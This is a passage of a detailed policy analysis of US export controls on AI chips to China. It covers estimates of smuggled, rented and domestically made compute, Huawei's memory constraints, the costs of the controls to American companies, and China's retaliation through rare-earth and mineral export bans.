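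The estimate depends most on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch's median assumption is that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the smuggling. Epoch based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it is hard to know whether chip smuggling is detected at a similar rate. If the true rate were 80%, the documented cases would be most of the trade, but if it were 10%, smuggled chips would probably outnumber legal ones.

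Two of the documented cases, involving the American server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the compute on Epoch's list. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro in March 2026 over a scheme involving $2.5 billion of servers, but in the indictment they explicitly identified only $510 million worth as having reached China.

The Megaspeed evidence is more contested. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and when Nvidia audited it, about 50,000 were missing. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. But Grunewald notes that two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. He also cites a report in The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments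 of about 240,000 banned chips to China, according to two people who know her. It is unclear how many of those were Megaspeed's. In late November, Bloomberg traced restricted Nvidia racks to a Chinese data centre linked to the same executive (Bonifacic 2026, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*). This is good evidence that some of the newest chips reached China, but it doesn't show how many.

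Shipping records confirm only a tiny fraction of the estimated trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It searched six months of government records and counted only chips named in the documents, so it would have missed any shipment labelled just "computer parts".

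The highest estimate, based on data from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). *No Red Flags* supports this estimate with a gap in trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country where it was made. If Taiwan ships a server to Malaysia and a trader sends it on to Shanghai, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan.

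Legal re-exports would produce the same kind of discrepancy, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone can sell to China, so the argument relies on price. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines, and the average rose sharply in 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates this trade at $11 billion or more for the year.

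The trade data are strong evidence of large-scale smuggling, but they don't establish the 1.5-gigawatt figure. If each unit is a $400,000 server with eight Nvidia chips, $11 billion buys about 220,000 chips, equivalent to around 500,000 H100s if they are B200s. *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* (Tom's Hardware) converts 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million chips. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the difference to re-exports from the United States, which it believes are the largest source, but its evidence is private.

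How much SemiAnalysis and Epoch disagree also depends on whether the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole data centres or only their AI chips, which use roughly half the power. If it covers whole data centres and many of the chips are H100s, the total could be little more than 1 million H100e. If it covers only the chips and most are B200s, the total exceeds 3 million. The lower figure is compatible with Epoch's range, especially since SemiAnalysis includes most of 2026. The higher figure would mean that Epoch missed most of the smuggling or that smuggling grew enormously within a year.

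### Renting abroad

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them. Megaspeed, for example, rented servers in South-East Asia to Alibaba. Until November 2026, such rentals were generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China.

Renting is the largest route by ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million H100e, but it is also the hardest to measure. Zakaria added up plausible ranges for known projects, then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The biggest known project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle built for ByteDance. The four major American cloud companies would not tell Zakaria how much of their compute serves Chinese firms.

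*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to about 9 million H100e. American cloud companies own around 16 million H100e, and the upper bound is roughly what might remain after American AI developers have rented their share. Chinese companies almost certainly rent less than that, since thousands of other businesses use the same clouds, but the public data are too limited to give a tighter upper bound.

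Chinese developers can probably use rented chips for large-scale training, although Zakaria doubts it because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. During training, chips mostly exchange data with others in the same building, so it matters little whether the engineers are in Johor or Beijing. A reader of the article suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle than the delay.

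### The chips TSMC made for Huawei

TSMC made many of the logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) in Huawei's Ascend processors, so counting those processors as domestic production is misleading. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, despite being cut off from the company in 2020.

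According to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's chip production, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo acted as a shell company and bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC for Huawei in 2024. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. The scheme came to light that October, when TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die from TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government.

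BIS then ordered TSMC to stop making AI chips at 7 nanometres and below for Chinese customers. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued the foundry due diligence rule. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. US export rules allow fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, so a $1 billion penalty would be consistent with $500 million of wafers.

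These measures came too late to stop Huawei from building up a large stock. An Ascend 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two. By SemiAnalysis's count, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and was on course for 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those chips needed around 2 million dies. SMIC made some Ascend dies in this period, but the 2.9 million from TSMC could have supplied nearly all that Huawei needed, even after some losses in packaging.

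Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026. They also believed Huawei was still using shell companies to get networking chips and a 5-nanometre server processor from TSMC, which would leave more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips.

### SMIC can make the processors, but Huawei lacks memory

SMIC has to make Ascend dies without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. It uses older machines and exposes the finest layers several times, which is slow and causes more defects. Epoch expects export controls to limit SMIC to 5- to 7-nanometre-class processes until at least 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

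Even so, SMIC can probably make enough dies for Huawei. Patel and colleagues conservatively forecast that it could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while producing millions of Ascend dies would require at most 20,000. Huawei has also shrunk the dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the Ascend 950, which makes each die less likely to contain a defect.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much scarcer. When a language model produces an answer, its processor has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting. China had hardly any HBM production when BIS announced controls on its import in December 2024. Full compliance wasn't required until the end of that month, and SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks before then. China accumulated about 13 million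 stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million 910C chips at eight stacks each.

Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Its median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends during the year, using memory from four sources:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---:|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
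| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026. Their forecast that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips was about right, but Huawei increased its total by designing the 950PR to use a slower type of memory. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and Huawei intends it mainly for processing a user's prompt, which depends less on memory than writing the answer does.

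Epoch estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will amount to 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), less than 4% of the 23 million H100e it expects Nvidia to sell that year. Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. The Institute for Progress is more pessimistic about Huawei and puts its 2026 output at 1% to 2% of America's, according to figures cited by the Hudson Institute.

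The outlook is worse still if Huawei can use only Chinese HBM. The main producer is CXMT, China's largest memory company. SemiAnalysis expects the wafers CXMT devotes to HBM to rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch's model, which also includes a smaller producer called XMC, breaks down Nvidia's advantage as follows:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
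|---|---:|---:|
| Supply of usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute produced | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The total is the product of the two rows above it. The memory gap shrinks as CXMT expands, but Nvidia's processors are likely to improve faster than Huawei's, so by 2028 the lower performance of each Ascend will limit Huawei almost as much as the supply of memory. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100e that year with Chinese HBM, compared with almost 100 million for Nvidia. Even if China smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it produces, which Epoch considers implausible, Huawei would make only about 11 million.

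In Epoch's most optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei produces the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s. The scenario assumes that Chinese memory production expands very rapidly, and Huawei's output would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028.

Huawei hopes to overcome its manufacturing limits by stacking layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It plans to first use this in an Ascend chip in 2030, and to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger. Epoch calculates that if 70% of Huawei's phone dies work, only about 12% of dies the size of Nvidia's largest would work, and only about 1% of stacks of two such dies. Nvidia is also expected to start stacking logic in 2028, with better transistors.

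These forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they look. Epoch is unsure even how powerful Nvidia's main chip for 2028 will be, and China's memory companies could expand faster than analysts expect. But the gap is so large that Huawei would need several unlikely successes to close it by 2030.

### Do the estimates agree?

An independent calculation gives Zakaria's total some support. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, his colleague Nick Corvino estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million H100e. The two compared results only after finishing, but Corvino's method involved even more guesswork than Zakaria's, so the close match is probably partly luck.

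A speech published by China's National Data Administration, and cited by a reader of Zakaria's article, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If this counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics on AI computing usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100e. Zakaria estimates that chips physically in China total 1.8 million H100e with smuggled chips and 1.4 million without. The official figure may count some hardware that he left out, but it makes a 2025 total several times his estimate seem unlikely.

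The three smuggling estimates are not fully independent, because they rely on many of the same news reports. Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Zakaria extended their work to 2025, and Epoch adapted part of their method for its own resale estimate. One new case can change the result considerably. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 when the Super Micro charges became public.

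An estimate could also count the same Megaspeed server twice, as rented compute in Malaysia and as a smuggled machine in China. Still, several estimates agree on the rough proportions. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's compute, and ChinaTalk's figures imply about 52%.

The share of AI compute that Chinese companies own legally is probably falling. Huawei's expected output for 2026 plus 40,000 H200s comes to less than 1 million H100e, which would be under 4% of what Huawei and Nvidia add that year. Counting Google's chips would lower the percentage further. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which manufactures them, shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter alone. Smuggling could reverse the fall only if SemiAnalysis's higher estimates are right.

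### Which routes the November 2026 rule closes

BIS's rule of 19 November restricts renting compute abroad, which may be China's largest source of compute. ChinaTalk estimates that rented compute makes up about 36% of China's total. Chinese companies could lose much of it if BIS refused every licence application and operators complied. Operators can't avoid the rule by building American chips into foreign-made servers, because BIS has excluded the usual exemption for goods with a small share of American content, as Morrison Foerster points out.

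The new licence requirement for five transit countries also makes smuggling harder. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Smugglers could move to other countries, such as India, which appeared in C4ADS's shipping records but is not among the five.

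Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. The new country requirements also do little about chips that smugglers buy in the United States and ship directly to China. SemiAnalysis believes these purchases are the largest source. Such exports were already illegal, so stopping them depends on inspections and prosecutions. Chinese companies may also be able to rent small amounts of compute from many unconnected operators.

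The rule doesn't directly affect SMIC's production of Huawei's Ascend chips, but SMIC may have less capacity for them if Chinese designers who lose access to TSMC and Samsung move their orders to SMIC. Patel and colleagues had warned in 2025 that other Chinese companies' access to TSMC was freeing up capacity at SMIC for Huawei.

### What the shortage has done to Chinese models

The shortage has delayed some Chinese models. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch attributes much of Huawei's difficulty to its software, which is far less mature than Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues argue that DeepSeek's R2 and V4 would have arrived sooner if Huawei had had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They estimate that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million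 910Cs in 2026.

China also has trouble concentrating its chips in one place, which matters for training the largest models. Epoch estimates that Huawei's Ascend data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Some Chinese commentators accept that the shortage will keep their country's best models behind. Tao quotes the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang, who says the gap with the top American models "could persist for quite some time", partly because large training clusters are so expensive. Tao also cites a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027 if Chinese developers lose access to both Nvidia chips and distillation (training one model on another's answers).

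Others argue that the controls have made Chinese developers more efficient and less dependent on the United States. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), by Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models, suggests that scarce compute probably encouraged many of the innovations Chinese developers have published. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which it trained on H800s, attracted worldwide attention for their efficiency.

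Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect more systematically in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted, relative to American researchers, towards topics such as compressing models and running them more cheaply. Around the time of major US policy announcements, Chinese developers also made more copies of open language-model projects to work on. The average rose by 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for projects associated with the United States.

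This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. The increase amounts to one extra copy of each project about every seven weeks, and Chinese interest in open models was growing rapidly anyway. The study can't show what Chinese researchers would have done with more chips. Efficiency gains also close less of the gap when developers publish their methods, because American companies can use the same methods on far more hardware.

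The evidence that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's is much stronger for running models than for training them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro runs on several Ascend systems, and Tao cites Chinese analysts who think Huawei and Cambricon chips can already do much of the work that companies had planned for the H200. But *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Hugging Face's May 2026 study of the 4,000 most downloaded models on its site, found that Zhipu was the only notable developer whose documentation disclosed training on Ascends. Others may train on them without disclosing it, since press reports have described DeepSeek doing so.

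Some leading Chinese developers appear to work hard to keep using Nvidia chips. Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites describe Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. The distributor had reportedly bought the servers from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

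## What do the existing controls cost, and who pays?

China provided about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025. Nvidia now sells hardly any AI chips there, but its total revenue in the three months to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, 103% more than in the same quarter of 2025. It expects about $130 billion in the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing.

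The controls can be costly even though Nvidia has grown. A company's loss is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned with the Chinese market open, and nobody can observe the second figure. The size of the loss depends largely on whether the company had other customers waiting. Nvidia had plenty, but many other American suppliers did not. China's retaliation has also hurt carmakers that have nothing to do with AI chips.

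### Who loses sales, and who gains them

The clearest losses come from goods that a new rule suddenly makes unsaleable. When the US government began requiring licences for the H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. AMD expected similar losses of up to $800 million on its MI308. Both companies had designed these chips to fit the earlier limits, so their losses resulted from the change in policy as well as from the controls themselves.

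American equipment makers have depended more on China than Nvidia did. For part of 2024, Applied Materials and Lam Research each got more than 40% of their revenue there, partly because Chinese factories were stockpiling machines before further restrictions. The controls therefore brought some sales forward before reducing others. Applied Materials expected the "affiliates rule" of September 2025 to cost it $600 million in its next financial year, or about 2% of its revenue.

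TSMC has lost Chinese customers with little visible damage. Huawei provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but in 2021, the first full year without Huawei, revenue still grew by about a quarter in dollar terms because other customers wanted the capacity. Samsung's foundry business has fewer customers waiting, so the orders it suspended in November 2026 are probably harder to replace.

The controls hurt Chinese buyers mainly by leaving them without the chips they want. By January 2026 they had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each, according to the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026). Those orders would be worth about $54 billion, but only about 40,000 of the chips had reached mainland China by early November, partly because of Beijing's own import restrictions. The Chinese state also spends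 heavily on replacements. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* records a $47.5 billion chip investment fund announced in May 2024, the third such round in a decade.

Foreign companies can profit when the United States restricts only its own. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a report for the think tank ITIF, models a complete break in semiconductor sales between the United States and China. American firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. South Korean firms would gain about $21 billion, European Union firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion and Japanese firms $12 billion, together about four-fifths of the American loss. Chinese firms would gain only $9 billion. The existing controls are far narrower, so $77 billion is not an estimate of their cost. But the model helps explain why American companies want any restrictions to bind their foreign competitors too.

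The foreign direct product rule costs foreign companies many sales. The November 2026 rule goes further and puts costs on countries that are mostly bystanders, since data centre companies in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries now need a licence that their American-owned competitors can avoid.

### What the studies measured

The most cited figure for the cost to American business, $130 billion, comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York working paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024, revised 2025). They collected the dates on which the US government put Chinese organisations on the Entity List and two similar lists, and used a commercial database of supply relationships to find the American companies that had been selling to them. Their share-price analysis covers 250 events affecting 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022.

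They then measured each supplier's "abnormal return", the part of its share-price movement that general market movements don't explain. They used trading data from 150 to 50 days before the announcement to estimate how each share normally moved with the market, then compared that with its movements afterwards. Affected suppliers lost 2.5% on average over the next 20 days, with most of the fall in the first few. The average loss was $857 million per supplier, which gives the total of roughly $130 billion across all 156.

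The total is less precise than it looks. For a slightly different window, the study's 95% confidence interval is 1.5% to 3.8%, which would mean losses of about $80 billion to $200 billion for the same companies. A fall in market value also reflects a change in what investors expect a company to earn over many years, including their fear of further restrictions, rather than money that anyone has already paid.

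The accounts of the affected companies show more tangible harm. Crosignani and colleagues compared these companies with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after. Revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6%, relative to the comparison group. Banks lent the affected companies less and charged them more. But capital spending did not fall significantly, which suggests that the companies still expected to grow.

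The suppliers also gave up more Chinese business than the law required. They became 50% to 75% more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because those customers might pass the goods on or be listed next. The suppliers did not gain a significant number of new customers at home or in allied countries to make up for the lost business.

This is good evidence that listing a Chinese company hurts its American suppliers. The comparison group rules out many other explanations, and the two groups were not diverging before the listings. The effect on revenue and jobs may be somewhat overstated, because the main analysis dropped 17 suppliers whose shares suffered more from a later listing event than from the first. Including them gave similar but noisier results.

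The study offers much less evidence about the AI chip controls, because it covers listings in many industries and nearly all of its share-price data come from before October 2022, when the first country-wide chip rules appeared. Most of the $130 billion relates to older listings, such as those of Huawei and its affiliates, although CEPA, a Washington think tank, presents it as the result of "new controls" in the race for advanced semiconductors.

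CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examines the October 2022 rules. It covers the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, all large chip companies traded in the United States. Its author, Andreas Schumacher, read transcripts of their investor calls to see which ones the controls had affected, then compared research spending in the two years before and after the rules.

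| | Affected companies | Other companies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Research spending after the 2019 Huawei listing | up about 30% | up about 30% |
| Patent filings after the 2019 Huawei listing | up 21% | up 12% |
| Research spending after the October 2022 controls | up 68% | up 27% |

Patent offices publish applications only after 18 months, so Schumacher had no patent figures for the later period. He found no managers in the transcripts who said the controls had reduced innovation.

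The 68% doesn't show that the controls were good for research. Most of the companies that lost Chinese AI customers in 2022 sold AI chips or the machines for making them, and demand for both rose sharply a few weeks later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Schumacher acknowledges this. Without the controls, the affected companies might have raised research spending even more. He also chose the companies from the September 2024 index, so any company that had shrunk enough to drop out by then is missing. His study can rule out a collapse in research at the leading firms, but it can't measure a modest loss.

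The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Crosignani and colleagues found losses in sales and jobs but not in investment, and Schumacher found that research spending kept growing. A company can lose a tenth of its sales and still fund the projects it considers most important, at least for a few years.

### When a chip for China displaces one for an American buyer

Neither study covers what happens to the factory capacity that a refused Chinese order would have used. IFP argues that in 2026 American customers would almost certainly use that capacity, so making an H200 for China leaves fewer chips for the United States. BIS's January 2026 licensing policy forbids diverting capacity from American customers to Chinese orders but gives no method for detecting it.

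The argument holds only if Chinese and American orders share at least one input, that input is scarce, and an American customer is next in line for it.

The H200 shares all its main inputs with newer chips. TSMC makes it on a 4-nanometre process that shares 85% to 90% of its tools with the 3-nanometre process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. It also needs the same packaging lines, and it uses the same type of HBM stack as Nvidia's B200.

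Advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging capacity were all scarce when IFP published its report in March. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had said that demand for 3-nanometre wafers was three times what the company could supply. The three big memory makers had sold all the HBM they could make in 2026, and Nvidia described TSMC's packaging capacity as oversubscribed until at least the middle of the year.

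The next buyers in line are probably mostly in the United States, which has about 75% of the world's AI compute. Nvidia had about 250,000 new H200s made for China in early 2026, then reportedly stopped production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, and used the capacity for Rubin chips instead.

IFP calculates the trade-off from memory. An H200 uses six HBM stacks and a B200 uses eight, so the 600,000 stacks in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. A B200 has a total processing performance of 36,000, compared with 15,824 for an H200. The United States therefore loses more computing power than China gains:

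0.75 × 36,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1.7

The same reasoning shows why refusing a Chinese order can cost Nvidia almost nothing. Its loss is the profit on that order minus the profit on whatever it makes instead. Nvidia takes in $4,500 per stack of memory from an H200 sold at $27,000. It would take in the same per stack from a B200 sold at $36,000, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that chips of that generation would cost $30,000 to $40,000. This ignores differences in other production costs, but the two uses of the memory are clearly close in value. If the factories had been idle, Nvidia would have no replacement order, and at its gross margin of about 75%, each unsold H200 would cost it around $20,000 in profit.

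The argument is much weaker for chips that already exist. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and most of its customers had moved on to newer products. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Leaving those chips in a warehouse doesn't free any factory capacity, and Nvidia has already paid to make them. IFP accepts that public evidence of harm to American buyers is weak in this case. It notes that an American company might still want H200s at $27,000, since online prices were $30,000 or more, but large customers may already have been able to get them for less.

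New production for China would also stop displacing American chips if wafers, memory and packaging all became easier to get, since a shortage of any one of them forces a choice between the two. The same would be true if Nvidia designed a product for China that avoided whichever input was scarce. And capacity freed by not producing for China might not go to American AI chips, because TSMC could give it to Apple for phones or to a customer building a data centre elsewhere.

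The ratio of 1.7 is a maximum, because IFP assumed that the supply of HBM was fixed. That assumption is reasonable for a few months but not for several years, since steady Chinese orders could help pay for new factories. But the shortages seem to have lasted. Between the second and third quarters of its 2027 financial year, Nvidia increased its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, and it still doubled its revenue without China.

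The United States might lose 1.7 units of compute for every unit China gains from chip sales, but it has far more compute to begin with. If Nvidia made a million new H200s for China, American buyers might lose the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, about 11% of the roughly 15 million in the country at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies would almost double the compute they legally owned. For anyone who cares about the American lead, the boost to China matters more than the displacement. The displacement argument is useful mainly as an answer to the objection that refusing to sell is expensive.

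### The case for selling

Supporters of chip sales argue that export controls threaten American innovation in the longer term. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that American firms are losing market share in China and with it the revenue they need to develop the next generation of technology. Long makes the same argument and wants the government to keep semiconductor controls to a minimum.

This argument fits Nvidia poorly, because the company has far more money than it can spend on research. In the quarter to October 2026 it made a net profit of $65.3 billion and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its total operating expenses. Another few billion from China would probably go to shareholders too. The argument is more convincing for equipment makers and smaller chip companies, which have thinner profits and no comparable queue of customers.

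A second argument is that sales keep China dependent on American products. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips are not improving the software for Huawei's chips, which is one of Huawei's main weaknesses. Dependence also lets Washington threaten to stop the sales, but the threat is useful only if Washington is willing to carry it out. Chinese leaders have seen Washington stop sales several times, so they have good reason to avoid becoming dependent again. That is presumably part of why they restricted imports of the H20 after the United States had agreed to allow its sale.

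The substitution argument is that cutting China off makes it replace American suppliers sooner. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes a more unified and urgent push for self-sufficiency in everything from AI processors to lithography. Some of the best evidence comes from the New York Fed study, in which Chinese companies on the US lists replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so they ended up with about as many as before. They also appear to have bought more from companies in other countries, including ASML, until the Dutch government restricted its exports. CEPA cites another study in which American controls between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations.

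Chinese companies would have tried to replace American suppliers anyway. Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014, years before the controls on Huawei. Selling to China can also help it build competitors, as CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* argues with the example of Tesla. Tesla's Shanghai factory helped Chinese suppliers become larger and more sophisticated, and they now supply Tesla's Chinese rivals, which have also hired many of its early employees. CSIS acknowledges that controls might not have prevented this.

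The effect of a sale on substitution also depends on what is sold. A finished AI chip competes with Huawei's products, so selling it could reduce demand for them. A wafer-etching machine helps SMIC make those products, so selling it speeds up substitution, even if it takes an order away from a Chinese toolmaker. The argument that selling H200s could slow substitution therefore does not apply to chipmaking equipment.

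Even for finished chips, the effect would probably have been small in 2026. A shortage of memory limits Huawei's output, and Chinese customers want more compute than Huawei can supply, so H200 imports would have added to Huawei's chips without replacing many of them. If Chinese memory production later expands and Huawei has to compete for customers, sales of Nvidia chips might slow Huawei down considerably, but only if Beijing lets Chinese companies buy them.

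### Retaliation from China

China's countermeasures have mostly hurt companies other than those that lose sales to the controls. The American memory-chip maker Micron was an exception. In May 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products, and the company said this put a low double-digit percentage of its revenue at risk. Since then, China's countermeasures have relied more on materials whose supply it dominates.

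In August 2023, China began requiring licences to export gallium, used in radio and power chips, and germanium, used in infrared lenses and fibre optics. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced controls on HBM and more chipmaking equipment, China banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and some very hard industrial materials.

The price of germanium in Europe roughly doubled between the first controls and early 2025, but the damage to the wider economy was limited. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 per cent. Some buyers also got around the ban, much as others get around the American controls on chips. Reuters found that in the five months from December 2024 the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, about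 as much as in the previous three years combined.

Rare earths gave China much more leverage. These metals go into the strong magnets in car motors, missiles and many other machines, and China makes most of the world's supply. It began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025, in response to American tariffs, not chip controls. In May, its exports of rare earth magnets were 74% lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory for a week because it ran out of parts. Exports recovered in the summer after the two governments reached a truce. In exchange for the rare earths, the United States dropped restrictions it had just imposed on chip design software for China.

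The next round began with the affiliates rule, which BIS issued at the end of September 2025. It extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on the list, so that they could no longer avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary. Ten days later, China greatly expanded its rare earth controls. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export some goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, a requirement that closely imitated the American foreign direct product rule. China also planned to review, case by case, sales of rare earths for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, which could have directly affected TSMC and its suppliers.

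These controls have no measured effects because China suspended them before the main provisions began. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, the United States and China each agreed to suspend their new measures for a year from November 2025. American equipment makers kept sales that the affiliates rule would have stopped, and carmakers and defence companies avoided another shortage. The suspension also weakened Washington's Entity List, since listed Chinese companies could go on using subsidiaries.

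After a year, the United States and China extended their suspensions of some export controls by only two months. The US dates come from BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). The Chinese dates come from AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

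| Suspended measure | Imposed by | Introduced | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule | United States | September 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| Expanded rare earth controls | China | October 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling "dual-use" goods, with civilian and military uses, to 16 American organisations | China | April 2025 | Two months from 10 November 2026 |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | China | December 2024 | 27 January 2027 |

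The last suspension has an important exception: China still bans sales of dual-use goods to American military users.

The truce has not prevented new disputes. In August 2026 China tightened export controls on drones and their components, began a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American organisations on a countermeasures list. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) describes these steps as a response to American restrictions on Chinese companies.

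In October China proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites and apps, as well as already public technology. The controls would cost American chip companies very little. Chinese AI developers that want to run their best models in foreign data centres could lose more, and BIS's November rule also restricts that business.

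China's response to that rule has so far been mostly verbal. Its foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", a condition that leaves room for a deal.

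Two days later, on 19 November, Trump and Xi had a friendly meeting in Shenzhen but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). On 24 November China renewed the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban. It could have let the ban return in retaliation for the new rule, but it seems to prefer keeping that threat for the January negotiations.

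## What happened when governments restricted chip producers before?

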